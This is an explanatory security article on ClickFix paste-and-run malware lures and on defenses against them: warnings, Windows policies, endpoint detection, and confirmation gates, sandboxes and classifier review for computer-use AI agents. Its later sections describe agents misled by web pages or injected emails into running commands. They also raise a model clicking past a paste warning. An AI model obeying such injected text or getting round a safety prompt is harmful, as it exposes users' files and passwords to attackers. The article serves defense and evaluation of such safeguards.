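On April 8, 2026, fifteen days after Apple's release, *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, 2026), a report for Jamf, described a Mac campaign that required no pasting. The lure was a fake Apple page about freeing up disk space. Clicking its button made the browser open Script Editor, the AppleScript editor included with every Mac, with the attacker's script already filled in. If the user ran the script, it downloaded a version of Atomic Stealer, which steals information from Macs.

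The user still had several chances to stop. The browser asked for permission to open Script Editor. On macOS 26.4, Script Editor then warned that the script came from an unidentified developer and asked whether to save it. After agreeing to both prompts, the user still had to run the script.

9to5Mac's *Security Bite* (2026) points out that Apple's paste warning could not help, because the command never passed through Terminal. Pasteboard command blocking presumably doesn't apply either, since XProtect starts its tracing when someone pastes into a terminal. AppleScript scanning does cover this route, because it inspects every AppleScript before macOS lets it run, including one that a web page has placed in Script Editor.

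It is not known whether the scanning stopped anyone from running this script. The scanning needs a matching signature, and neither Apple nor Jamf has said whether Apple had one when the campaign began. Jamf also doesn't say how many victims there were or which macOS versions they used. It discovered the campaign through its product's behavioral detection, which suggests that the script ran on at least one Mac, but that Mac may have had an older version of macOS.

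Xhaflaire and 9to5Mac both present the campaign as a way around Apple's new warning. The timing fits, but fifteen days is short enough that attackers could already have been working on the technique. Xhaflaire also notes that Script Editor has a well-documented history in malware, so it is safer to say that Apple's warning made an existing alternative more attractive.

An Apple security change may have made Terminal popular with attackers in the first place. 9to5Mac traces the rise of ClickFix on Macs to macOS Sequoia, which removed an easy way to open unsigned apps. Attackers who had relied on fake installers then had more reason to use pasted commands, which avoid the check on apps. Microsoft saw one Mac campaign switch from disk images that victims had to open and install to commands that they pasted into Terminal.

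Attackers have also continued to use Terminal since macOS 26.4. *Modular macOS Stealer Uses Kill Loops to Force Password Entry* (Mascellino, July 2026) describes ClickLock Stealer, which begins with a command pasted into Terminal. The security company Group-IB counted at least 100 victims in 33 countries in about two months. If a victim refuses to enter their password, the malware keeps closing their programs for up to 83 hours. It also suppresses security warnings by shutting down the Mac's notifications for about six hours, so a warning that comes after the command has run may never reach the user.

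A month later, Coker (2026), in *Novel macOS Infostealer AmnesiaStealer Spread via ClickFix*, described a fake GitHub download page that offered installation through Terminal as a convenience for advanced users. Apple's warning tends to exempt such users. The overlap may be a coincidence, because several families of Mac malware use the same page template.

These two campaigns don't show that the paste warning is ineffective. Neither report gives the victims' macOS versions. AmnesiaStealer contains exploits for flaws that Apple has already patched, so its makers evidently expect to find some Macs without recent updates, and those Macs may not have the warning. The count of ClickLock's victims also leaves out anyone who saw the warning and clicked "Don't Paste".

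### How often people ignore warnings

Nobody appears to have published how often people click through a paste warning. The nearest evidence comes from browser warnings about malicious websites. *Your Reputation Precedes You*, by Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, analyzed nearly 3.9 million malware warnings that Chrome displayed over four weeks in early 2014. Users ignored 13.1% of the warnings about sites they had not visited before and 25.4% of those about sites in their browsing history.

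For familiar sites, the share of warnings ignored varied by day, from 15.6% to 54.3%. The researchers could not fully explain this variation, though they suspected news reports and word of mouth. They also cite earlier figures of 7% for Firefox's malware warning and under 5% for Internet Explorer's, so a rate measured on one warning may not apply to another.

In a survey of 1,397 people, the same researchers asked why someone might ignore the warning. Participants thought a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realize that attackers can break into reputable sites. This is a problem for paste warnings, because many lures appear on reputable sites or imitate trusted brands.

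Other reasons also suggest that people would ignore paste warnings more often than the 13.1% for unfamiliar sites. Someone who sees a browser warning has usually just clicked a link, while someone who sees a paste warning has already followed several instructions and may believe they are one step from fixing a problem. Chrome's malware warnings were also nearly always correct, while Apple's warning appears for harmless text as well. One reason to expect the opposite is that Mac users see Apple's warning so rarely that they have little chance to get used to it.

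The share of attacks a warning stops is the share of would-be victims who see it multiplied by the share of those who heed it. For example, if half of the people about to paste a malicious command into Terminal meet Apple's conditions for showing the warning, and a quarter of those click "Paste Anyway", the warning stops 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%, of the attacks. Better wording that cut click-through to 10% would raise this to 45%. Showing the original dialog to 80% of the victims would raise it to 60%.

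Only Apple can know the real numbers, but the example suggests that narrowing the exemptions could help more than improving the wording. Narrowing them wouldn't work if the people who lost their exemption saw the warning every day and learned to dismiss it. A modest change might avoid this, such as still warning people who have opened Terminal only once or twice in the past month.

Apple could also remove the "Paste Anyway" button. Almuhimedi and colleagues explain that Chrome kept its equivalent because a determined user might otherwise turn off the protection altogether or open the same site in a browser that doesn't block it, and either would leave them worse off. The same reasoning applies to a warning that appears regardless of the text's content, since most of what people paste is harmless and they will sometimes need to proceed. It is less persuasive for known malware, for which Apple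 offers no such button.

### When an agent does the pasting

These protections were designed for people, but some will also work for computer-use agents. BlockBlock and Apple's two paste protections will miss commands that an agent runs through a direct shell tool. Defender's clipboard monitor will also miss them if the agent reads a command from the page and writes it out itself. AppleScript scanning should still apply, because it covers every script, whether a person or an agent runs it.

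An agent that copies a command and pastes it into a terminal window is easier to protect. Without relying on the agent's judgment, Defender can clear the clipboard before the agent pastes, and pasteboard command blocking can stop what the command starts.

Apple's paste warning is a poor fit even for this kind of agent. Computers that run agents often have developer tools installed, and an agent that regularly uses Terminal keeps restarting the 30-day count. If the dialog does appear, a cautious model might stop and tell the user, while another might treat it as an obstacle and click "Paste Anyway". There seems to be no public test of which happens more often. Software could leave the choice to a person, but this would help only if that person doesn't automatically approve the agent's requests.

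## Restricting and monitoring commands on the computer

If the browser allows the copy and the user pastes the command without seeing a warning, whether it does harm depends on what the computer allows and what its security software detects. An administrator can remove access to the tools that pasted commands need. This works even against malware that no security company has seen before, but it hinders people who use those tools for work. Endpoint detection leaves the tools available and looks for malicious uses, so it interferes less with people's work but probably misses more attacks.

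### Switching off the Run dialog

Administrators have been able to use a policy to remove the Run dialog since at least Windows 2000. According to Microsoft's *Remove Run menu from Start Menu*, the policy removes the Run command from the Start menu and its equivalent from Task Manager, and disables the keyboard shortcut. When someone follows a typical lure and presses the shortcut, the dialog doesn't open. The policy doesn't depend on recognizing a malicious address or command, so it still works when attackers change the address or disguise the command better.

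Most people would lose little if the Run dialog were disabled. *The Return of the Albanian Computer Virus* (DAK, 2026) lists a few side effects, such as no longer being able to type the location of a shared folder into Internet Explorer, a browser that Microsoft has mostly retired. Office workers who open programs by clicking may never notice the change, but support technicians who open system tools from the Run dialog all day would need an exemption.

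In a company that manages its computers with Active Directory, Microsoft's long-standing system for this, an administrator can apply the policy by changing one setting. DAK finds this "markedly less trivial" in companies that use only Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud service for managing accounts and devices, where the administrator has to use a script. Microsoft recommends the policy for anyone who doesn't need the dialog in their daily work. In August 2026 guidance, it also suggests auditing the dialog's use as an alternative to blocking it.

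On the project page for the ClickGrab tool, the developer mhaggis calls disabling the Windows Run dialog the strongest mitigation against these lures. But this blocks only one way to run a command, and Microsoft states in the policy's documentation that people can still run programs in other ways. *Malicious Copy and Paste*, the security company Red Canary's review of 2025, describes a variant called FileFix that uses File Explorer's address bar instead. KongTuke, a criminal network that redirects visitors from hacked WordPress sites, used both versions that year. Red Canary also suggests disabling other Windows shortcuts. Read literally, this includes the shortcut for pasting, which few office workers could do without.

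Huntress, a company that monitors its customers' computers for attacks, offers a service called Managed ESPM that blocks the Run shortcut only for users with no history of using it, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *Huntress Managed ESPM Attack Reduction Disrupts ClickFix PowerShell Abuse*. The service starts in a learning mode, then previews what it would block, and begins blocking when the customer is ready. More than 1 million Windows computers took part in early access before the general release on December 1, according to IT Business Net's *Huntress Announces Availability of Managed ESPM* (2026), which reproduces the company's press release. That figure does not measure how many infections the service prevented.

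With this approach, administrators don't have to work out who needs an exemption, a task that may be a large part of why companies put off such a policy. It resembles Apple's 30-day rule for Terminal, except that it blocks people with no history instead of showing them a warning they can click through. It could also share that rule's weakness of treating a little past use as experience, since even someone who has already fallen for a lure has a history of use. Its effectiveness depends largely on how much past use it requires.

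### Limiting PowerShell and unknown programs

A company could go further and prevent ordinary users from starting PowerShell or Command Prompt. This would defeat most known Windows lures, wherever people paste the command. However, Red Canary has seen little sign that large companies do this, and warns that many Windows processes and third-party programs depend on these tools. An installer or login script might fail for no obvious reason, and the IT department would have to trace each failure. The restriction makes most sense on computers used for a fixed set of tasks, such as those at a reception desk.

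Microsoft recommends several milder limits:

- An application control rule can prevent the Run dialog from launching Windows' own command tools. People can still use the dialog to open a folder, and other software can still use PowerShell in the background.
- PowerShell's Constrained Language Mode keeps everyday commands but withholds features that give scripts deeper access to Windows. Some administrators' scripts need those features and will stop working.
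- PowerShell can refuse to run script files without a trusted signature. Someone then has to sign the company's own scripts, and the rule does little about text pasted straight into PowerShell, because no script file is involved.

Application control allows only programs that are on an approved list or have other evidence of being trustworthy, whereas the usual approach to malware is to block programs known to be bad. Windows 11 includes a consumer version, which Eric Lawrence describes in text/plain's *Smart App Control*. Smart App Control checks all the code that Windows and its script engines load, including libraries bundled with a program. If a file has no valid signature, Windows looks it up with a Microsoft cloud service and loads it only if the service lists it as trustworthy. Smart App Control also refuses to open about 40 risky file types from untrusted sources, and the message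 it shows has no override button.

Signature checks don't keep PowerShell from starting, since Microsoft signs it, but they may stop what PowerShell downloads. In the TerminalFix campaign of August 2026, the pasted command downloaded a genuine Windows program along with a malicious library, which the program loaded automatically. A check on the program alone would have found a valid signature, but Smart App Control would also have checked the library and should have blocked it because it was unsigned. Smart App Control might not have blocked the last stage, a malicious script that ran in an unmodified, signed copy of Python.

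Lawrence says that Smart App Control works well for most consumers but is too disruptive for developers and companies, who often use unsigned or little-known code. Windows therefore monitors how someone uses a new computer to determine whether to turn the feature on. Until April 2026, people who turned it off, even as an experiment, could not turn it back on. They now can, at least in the latest versions of Windows 11.

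When Smart App Control is on, Microsoft Defender monitors most programs less closely, on the assumption that Windows has already checked them. It still closely monitors programs of particular interest, such as those that run scripts. Without that exception, Smart App Control might do more harm than good against paste-and-run lures.

Companies can write their own rules with Microsoft's AppLocker or App Control, but someone has to update the rules as the company's software changes. This is manageable for a call center that uses the same few programs all year, but much harder for a software company whose employees produce new unsigned programs every day.

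### How endpoint detection follows a command

Where people keep access to these tools, security software has to distinguish malicious use from legitimate use. A pasted command leaves several kinds of evidence, and an agent's commands leave many of the same kinds.

When a program starts, Windows records its parent process, the program that started it. The Run dialog belongs to Windows Explorer, the program behind the desktop and taskbar, so Explorer is the parent of whatever someone launches there. It is normal for Explorer to start PowerShell on an administrator's computer, but unusual on an accountant's. Red Canary advises watching for PowerShell itself starting Windows tools it rarely has reason to start, since attackers often use one trusted tool to launch another.

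Endpoint detection also records the command line, the full text that started the program. This text contains much of what makes a pasted command malicious, such as an instruction to download something and run it immediately. One of Red Canary's rules matches command lines that combine a web address with a little-used Windows tool for running small web-based applications. The company calls it one of its easiest rules and says that an unusually high share of the rule's alerts are real. This is plausible, because few people have a legitimate reason to use the tool that way.

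Windows keeps a list of what people enter in the Run dialog. The list, called RunMRU for "most recently used", is in the registry, the database where Windows stores its settings. Red Canary says that most paste-and-run attacks add an entry. Microsoft's researchers search the list for tools that can download or run code, shortened web links, scripts disguised as music or video files, and messages confirming that the user is not a robot. Hardly anyone would have an innocent reason to enter such a message in the Run dialog.

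RunMRU doesn't include commands that people paste into a terminal, and Windows adds no entry if the program fails to start. An entry therefore means the command has already run, so the list is more useful for working out what happened than for preventing it.

Attackers often encode a command to hide what it does, but PowerShell has to decode it before running it. Windows lets antivirus software scan the decoded script at that moment, which can block an attack. PowerShell can also log the code if an administrator turns this on, but the log only helps if a person or other software reads it.

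The command usually has to download something, so security software can still keep the malware out by blocking the connection after the command has run. In early 2025, Microsoft's analysts found that people were running ClickFix commands on thousands of devices a month even though those devices had endpoint detection. The analysts responded by automatically collecting disguised commands from RunMRU, extracting the web addresses and blocking the new malicious ones, which could protect other people who met the same lure.

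Domain blocklists come too late to protect the first victims. Bitdefender's *How ClickFix cyberattack technique works* points out that criminals can set up new domains quickly and may have infected thousands of people by the time a domain is blocklisted. The company, which sells security software, also thinks that looking for suspicious parent and child processes provides little coverage. Red Canary, which sells monitoring, says the best detection rules combine process relationships with command-line patterns. Both views can be right if a process relationship is weak evidence of an attack by itself but much stronger when combined with a command-line pattern.

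Some signs of an attack appear later and don't depend on where the victim pasted the command. For example, Microsoft's *ACR Stealer two observed intrusion chains amid increased threat activity* (2026) recommends watching for attempts to read the files where browsers keep passwords. Two campaigns that delivered ACR Stealer, a password-stealing program, began with ClickFix but then followed quite different steps. Detection at this stage can catch both, but it leaves less time to stop the theft.

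### What process monitoring misses on a Mac

Wardle rejected process monitoring for BlockBlock partly because a terminal can carry out some of a pasted command without starting a process. The shell, the program inside a terminal window that reads and carries out each line, starts other programs for some instructions but handles many simple ones itself, such as printing a line of text. These are called built-ins.

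A pasted text might store scrambled data, print a reassuring message and then start a download program. The first two steps can run entirely inside the shell. Security software would detect the download program starting, along with any text the shell passed to it, but not everything the user pasted.

Ideally, security software would check pasted text before the shell receives it. Apple's Endpoint Security system lets third-party security software approve or block certain events before they happen. These events include starting a program, but they did not include pasting when Wardle examined the system in February 2026.

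Endpoint detection still has some use on Macs. Most of these attacks eventually have to start another program, contact a server or read private files, and security software can detect all of those actions. But it has to identify the attack from partial evidence, after some of it has run.

### Why most alerts can be false

Endpoint detection has the same trouble with false alarms as the browser checks, because malicious commands are so rare. Suppose a firm's computers launch 1,000,000 commands and scripts a day, counting everything that runs in the background, and four of them are malicious. The share of alerts that are real is

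(d × M) / (d × M + f × H)

where M is the number of malicious launches, H is the number of harmless ones, d is the detection rate, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless launches that the rule flags. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
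| Broad rule | 90% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1,000 | 0.36% |
| Broad rule that misses nothing | 100% | 0.1% | 4 | 1,000 | 0.40% |
| Narrow rule | 50% | 0.001% | 2 | 10 | 17% |

The broad rule correctly ignores 99.9% of harmless launches, but only about one in 280 of its alerts is real. Detecting every attack would barely raise that share. The narrow rule misses half the attacks, but a small team could investigate its 12 alerts a day, while nobody could properly investigate the broad rule's 1,000.

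A rule can reach such a low false-positive rate by requiring several signs at once. Another of Red Canary's rules flags PowerShell when it runs an encoded command, connects to an outside server and saves a program file. If one harmless launch in 1,000 involves an encoded command, and one in 100 of those also does the other two things, the rule flags one harmless launch in 100,000. But it misses any attack that lacks one of the signs, such as malware that runs only in memory.

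Four malicious launches a day would be unusually bad for most firms. If a firm had one a month instead, the narrow rule would have a 50% chance of detecting it and would produce about 300 false alarms a month, so roughly one alert in 600 would be real.

A firm can do much better by monitoring places where harmless activity is rare. Suppose 1,500 of its employees almost never use the Run dialog, and together they open it innocently ten times a month. If one employee a month also opens it because of a lure, and the firm investigates every use, one alert in 11 is real. This is a good argument for Microsoft's suggestion that firms reluctant to block the dialog audit it. It also suggests that Huntress is right to consider who has used the dialog before.

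Security software can also stop a suspicious process without waiting for an analyst. A false alarm then breaks a legitimate program instead of wasting an analyst's time, so automatic blocking needs a very low false-positive rate too.

### From the Run dialog to Windows Terminal

In February 2026, Microsoft observed a campaign that told victims to open Windows Terminal directly. Microsoft said this let attackers bypass protections against misuse of the Run dialog and made the activity look like ordinary administrative work, according to SecurityWeek's *ClickFix Attack Uses Windows Terminal to Evade Detection*. Disabling the Run dialog does not stop this lure. The lure leaves no trace in RunMRU, and the parent process is a terminal, as it is when an administrator types a command.

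But most of the other evidence remained. The pasted command still started PowerShell with encoded instructions, and the attack then created scheduled tasks and stole data from browsers. RunMRU alone would not have revealed the change, but defenders who also monitored command lines and later behavior had a reasonable chance of noticing it.

The TerminalFix campaign in August also used terminals. According to Microsoft's analysis, long, multi-line scripts are more likely to run successfully in a terminal than in the Run dialog, which has a small character limit. Attackers might therefore have moved to terminals even if no company had disabled the dialog.

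After the victim pasted the command, the malicious library downloaded more malware hidden inside ordinary-looking images, then arranged for the genuine Windows program to start again every hour. The malware searched the organization's network for administrators' accounts and important servers, among other things. Finally, it opened a tunnel that let the attackers reach other computers on the network. Microsoft did not observe what, if anything, they did with this access.

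Defenders had several chances to detect this, but detection got harder toward the end. The genuine Windows program normally runs from one system folder, so Microsoft suggests an alert for when it runs from anywhere else. The tunnel was harder to spot because it looked like an ordinary encrypted web connection from the outside. Responding to an infection also takes much more work than stopping one pasted command. Microsoft advises organizations that find signs of the campaign to assume that the attackers have access to the network, and to replace any passwords and other credentials the attackers could have reached from the infected computer.

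Attackers still use the Run dialog, however. Microsoft's *ClickFix variant CrashFix deploying Python RAT trojan* (2026) describes a January campaign that crashed the victim's browser and then offered a fix through the dialog. In May, Huntress investigated another attack that began there. Capstone Technologies Group reports that attacks of this style account for 31% of the signals Huntress's monitoring team receives. If Red Canary is right that most attacks left a RunMRU entry, a company that disabled the dialog early in 2025 would have blocked most of that year's lures. The setting would give less protection now, but still enough to be worth the little trouble it causes.

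Microsoft said in November that attacks are harder to detect and block because commands can be run from many different places. If a company blocks one, attackers can use another. Restricting PowerShell itself would cover attacks that need it, whether they start from the Run dialog or a terminal, but fewer companies can accept this restriction than any other.

### Counts of attacks and independent tests

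Most of the numbers that security companies publish about ClickFix count attacks the company noticed. Red Canary detected 448 threats that used malicious copying and pasting in 2025, affecting 13.9% of its customers. To calculate its detection rate, we would also need to know how many threats it missed. The rate would be about 90% if it missed 50 and 50% if it missed 448.

Huntress's 31% figure is no more helpful here. The company's press release presents it as ClickFix's share of malicious activity on customers' computers over 90 days, which differs slightly from Capstone's description. Either way, the figure measures how much of Huntress's work comes from ClickFix, so it could rise because detection improved, attacks increased or other threats declined.

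Microsoft's finding about thousands of devices a month is more informative because it is closer to a count of failures. It shows that people often ran the command despite endpoint detection, but not how many of those devices ended up with working malware, since the detection software may have stopped the attack a moment later.

Alert Overload's *ClickFix the RAT that almost got away* (2025) is a defender's account of an incident in which a remote-control tool ran twice on a victim's computer. Endpoint detection killed it in less than a second each time, and the team cut the computer off from the network about seven minutes after the first notification. In the organization's earlier cases, the software had usually blocked the first stage of such attacks and had always blocked the malware itself. These results are encouraging, but they come from one team.

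VPNCentral's *Hackers Use ClickFix Prompt to Install MSI Package and Launch Hands-On-Keyboard Attack* reports that the first computer infected in the May case had no monitoring software. The attackers had time to install several pieces of malware and spread to other machines before anyone could see them. Because a product can't detect attacks on computers where it isn't installed, a company may gain more by finding its unmonitored computers than by switching to a slightly better product.

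Independent laboratories measure protection more carefully because they choose the attacks themselves and so know what each product missed. In AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026), Kaspersky, Bitdefender and Elastic each scored 99.8% across 400 real-world cases, according to J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up*. Each therefore missed one case. None of the products raised a false alarm on common business software.

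These results are impressive, but the 99.8% is an average over all the cases and doesn't measure how often products detect pasted commands. If ten of the 400 cases had been paste-and-run attacks, for example, a product could have failed one of those ten and still scored 99.8% overall. The false-alarm result covers common business software, which security companies have had the chance to check in advance. It leaves out the hardest cases, such as an administrator's homemade script, which may look a lot like an attack.

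Organizations can test their defenses with Atomic Red Team, a free collection of attack simulations. One simulation opens the Run dialog, enters an encoded PowerShell command and starts the Windows calculator. Another imitates the RunMRU entry that a real attack would leave. Red Canary recommends checking whether the security software blocked the simulation, raised an alert or at least recorded it. If it did none of these, the organization has found a gap. An alert shows that the software recognizes a well-known example, but it may still miss new lures.

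## Requiring confirmation before an agent runs a command

Endpoint detection checks a command as it starts. An agent's developer can step in earlier, because the model only proposes actions and the software around it carries them out. A confirmation gate requires the agent to get a person's approval after the model proposes an action and before the software carries it out. It can cover commands sent through a direct shell tool, which paste warnings and clipboard monitors miss. But it works only if the agent stops to ask and the person notices that something is wrong. In published tests, agents have usually asked when they should, but people have seldom noticed the problem.

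### Who decides when to ask

The most dependable way to require confirmation is a fixed rule in the software. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked for confirmation by default before it ran commands or changed files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Such a rule doesn't depend on the model's assessment of a command, so the software still asks for confirmation when a lure fools the model.

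For computer use, OpenAI relies more on the model's judgment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company trains its models to follow a written confirmation policy, which it places in the instructions the model receives before the user's request. OpenAI can update the policy quickly if a problem appears, and outside developers can supply their own. But the model has to recognize that an action needs approval, and if a web page has convinced it that running a command is routine, it may not ask.

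Google's *Computer use*, a guide to building agents with its Gemini models, describes an internal safety system that can classify an action the model proposes as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. If the action needs confirmation, the developer's own application has to ask the user. Google's sample code for this step is a placeholder that displays the safety system's explanation and continues as if the user had agreed. If a developer forgot to replace it, the agent would carry out these actions without the user's approval.

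In Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents, the agent emails a designated reviewer and waits. If nobody answers before a deadline, the run stops. Microsoft warns that these requests depend on the model's probabilistic behavior and tells customers not to treat them as a fail-safe.

| Product | What decides to ask | What it asks about | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Code with manual approval | Fixed rules | Commands and file changes that no rule already allows | Approves or refuses each one, or tells the software to stop asking |
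| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 using a computer | The model, following a written policy | High-risk actions, such as payments and important messages | Confirms or refuses |
| Google: Gemini's Computer Use tool | An internal safety system | Seven categories of action, including payments, messages and changes to data | Answers a prompt that the developer has to build |
| Microsoft: Copilot Studio | The model | Missing information and actions that need confirmation | Replies by email or in a side panel |

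### Which actions need approval

Most of these policies seem designed for an agent's honest mistakes, such as buying the wrong item or emailing the wrong person. Operator, the computer-use agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, had instructions to ask for confirmation before the final step of any task with external side effects, but not before intermediate steps. Johann Rehberger obtained these instructions, and Willison quotes them in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*.

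A verification lure presents its command as this kind of intermediate step. A user who wants a price list has no purchase or message to approve at the end, so a model that applied the rule literally might run the command without confirmation. This mattered little for Operator, which worked in its own browser, but the same rule would be risky for an agent with a terminal.

None of Google's seven categories explicitly covers terminal commands either. The closest is data modification, which covers file system changes, and developers can switch it off. Google also publishes sample instructions for the model to ask before it downloads or saves files from the web. These apply to a pasted command that fetches malware, but the model has to recognize that they do. A rule that listed terminals, script editors and the Run dialog would leave less to the model's judgment.

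### A vague prompt and an informative one

Suppose an agent that is fetching a price list for a user believes a verification lure on the supplier's website and asks to use a terminal. The user could see either of these prompts:

| | Vague prompt | Informative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Open Terminal | Run a command in Terminal, with the full command displayed |
| Reason | To complete verification | The web page asked for this. You asked only for a price list |
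| Effect | Not stated | Downloads a program from an unrelated website and starts it |
| Access | Not stated | The program could read your files and saved passwords |

The vague prompt gives the user no reason to refuse. The only explanation it includes is the attacker's, and the user probably wants the agent to get past the check. The informative prompt shows that the agent would run an unknown program to get a price list, and a user can notice that mismatch without understanding the command.

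The companies' own examples include vague prompts. The sample explanation in Google's guide, "Must check check-box", omits what the box is for. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) has a more worrying case. A user asked Operator to check their email, and the inbox contained a message that posed as direct instructions to Operator to take a survey. Operator stopped and asked whether to proceed, which is what OpenAI wanted to demonstrate. But its question repeated the attacker's story as fact, describing the message as an email from the user with a survey the user had requested.

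Software can fill in much of the confirmation prompt without the model's help, including the exact command, the address it contacts and the page that was open at the time. This is safer than relying on an explanation from a model that the lure may have deceived. If the command is too scrambled for the software to describe, the prompt should clearly display that fact, since it is a good reason to refuse.

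The developer must also decide what happens after a refusal. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* mentions sending the model different feedback or ending the session. For a suspected lure, ending the session seems wiser, because an agent that stays on the page may look for another way to pass the "check".

### Allowlists and "always allow"

An allowlist specifies which actions an agent can take without approval. Claude Code users can create their own rules, for example to let the agent run a code formatter without asking. A narrow rule like this carries little risk, but a rule that allows every Python command also allows any program someone can write in Python, including one that downloads malware.

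Broad permission rules are common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that amount to much the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, so a pasted command would run in them without a confirmation prompt.

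Allowlists can also restrict an agent. Microsoft's *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* describes a preview feature that limits which websites and desktop programs an agent may operate. An administrator who leaves terminals off that list blocks the usual route for a pasted command without relying on anyone to read a confirmation prompt. According to Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision*, OpenAI offers companies similar limits and lets them set when a person must confirm an action.

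### Handing a CAPTCHA back to the user

Some confirmation rules depend on what is on the screen. Google's sample instructions forbid the model to solve or bypass a CAPTCHA, or any other check that a visitor is human, even if it could. The model must tell the user and ask for confirmation. Google also shows developers how to add a tool that lets the model hand control to the user and give a reason.

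A rule that an agent must stop at every human-verification box is unusually well suited to verification lures, because the agent will stop at a fake box without having to recognize that it is fake. The rule won't help with a lure that poses as an error message or an installation guide, and it still depends on the model following its instructions.

The hand-back also exposes a person to the lure. If the agent was working on an isolated machine, a command it ran there might have done little damage, but a user who opens the page on their own computer and completes the "check" could lose their passwords. The user may also trust the page more because the agent chose it. A good hand-back message would therefore mention that the "check" involves running a command, which a genuine CAPTCHA never requires.

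Google's wording also seems to let the agent continue once the user agrees. A user who agrees to a CAPTCHA probably did not mean to approve a terminal command, so the command should require a separate confirmation.

OpenAI's watch mode supervises the agent more strictly. On sensitive sites, such as email, it pauses the agent whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. This gives the user a chance to see a lure when the agent encounters it, but watch mode is unlikely to apply to a page such as a supplier's public price list, which probably wouldn't count as sensitive.

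### How often agents ask when they should

Since January 2025, OpenAI has measured how often its agents ask for confirmation when it is needed. Its test of Operator used 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in May on a version of Operator built on its o3 model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for the agent that followed in July.

| Agent or model | General confirmation rate | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
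|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

Small differences between these scores mean little. The July 2025 card lists the two versions of Operator at 90.8% and 92.1%, one or two points below their original scores, and OpenAI considers the 91% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test. The general rate has stayed in the low nineties for 18 months, although the models have become far more capable.

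Agents ask for confirmation most reliably before making payments or sending important messages, where the need is obvious. OpenAI publishes no separate score for terminal commands. These tests cover ordinary risky tasks, so they don't measure whether an agent still asks after a web page has misled it.

Without safeguards, OpenAI's Operator made 13 mistakes on 100 typical tasks. Five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90% but doesn't explain the calculation. If Operator had asked for confirmation before about 92% of these mistakes, users would have had to catch about 98% of those to get a 90% reduction.

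### Whether people read the question

The obvious objection to requiring confirmation is that people who approve nearly every prompt stop reading them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode.

The 97% doesn't prove this on its own, because most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and "yes" is usually the right answer. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they can be critical when they pay attention. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

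Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

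The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was meant to be easy to recognize. A command from a lure can look like routine software installation, so users might do even worse with it. Chrome users did much better with the malware warnings that Almuhimedi and colleagues studied, perhaps because those were rarer.

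The calculation is the same as for paste warnings. If an agent asked for confirmation 93% of the time and its user refused 13.6% of the time, as these testers did, the confirmation step would stop about 13% of dangerous actions (0.93 × 0.136). Making the agent ask every time would barely change this, but doubling the refusal rate would raise it to about 25%.

The experiment also suggests that displaying the command isn't enough, since the testers could read it and most approved it anyway. A plain description of what the command does might help more, but Anthropic didn't test one. The other way to get users to pay more attention is to ask them for confirmation less often.

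### Fewer prompts through sandboxing

Sandboxing means running the agent in an environment with limited access, such as a virtual machine with none of the user's files. Many actions then need no approval, because the worst they can do is damage the sandbox. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all recommend isolating computer-use agents.

Network limits matter most against paste-and-run lures because they can block the download. At launch, OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a terminal but restricted its network requests largely to downloading images and certain datasets, such as official government data. If the agent had followed a typical lure, the download should have failed even if neither the agent nor the user suspected anything.

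The same limits interfere with legitimate work. A programmer's agent has to download software packages, and an office assistant may need the user's email. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Its design post doesn't measure how many confirmation prompts a sandbox eliminates or how many attacks it contains.

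A sandbox also protects only what is outside it. If the user logs in to their email inside the sandbox so that the agent can answer messages, malware running there may be able to steal that login.

### Automatic review of routine actions

Another way to reduce confirmation prompts is to let a second model review the agent's actions. Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026, made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August, and announced in October that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

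Auto mode allows harmless actions without review, including reading files and editing files inside the project. A classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands. Auto mode ignores the user's broadest "always allow" rules, so the classifier still reviews a lure's Python command even if the user has allowed all Python commands. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to take over the approvals.

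The classifier is given the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has read, which a separate filter screens. This should help against a verification lure. In the price-list example, the classifier is given the user's request for a price list and the agent's proposal to download and run a stranger's program, without the story about a human check.

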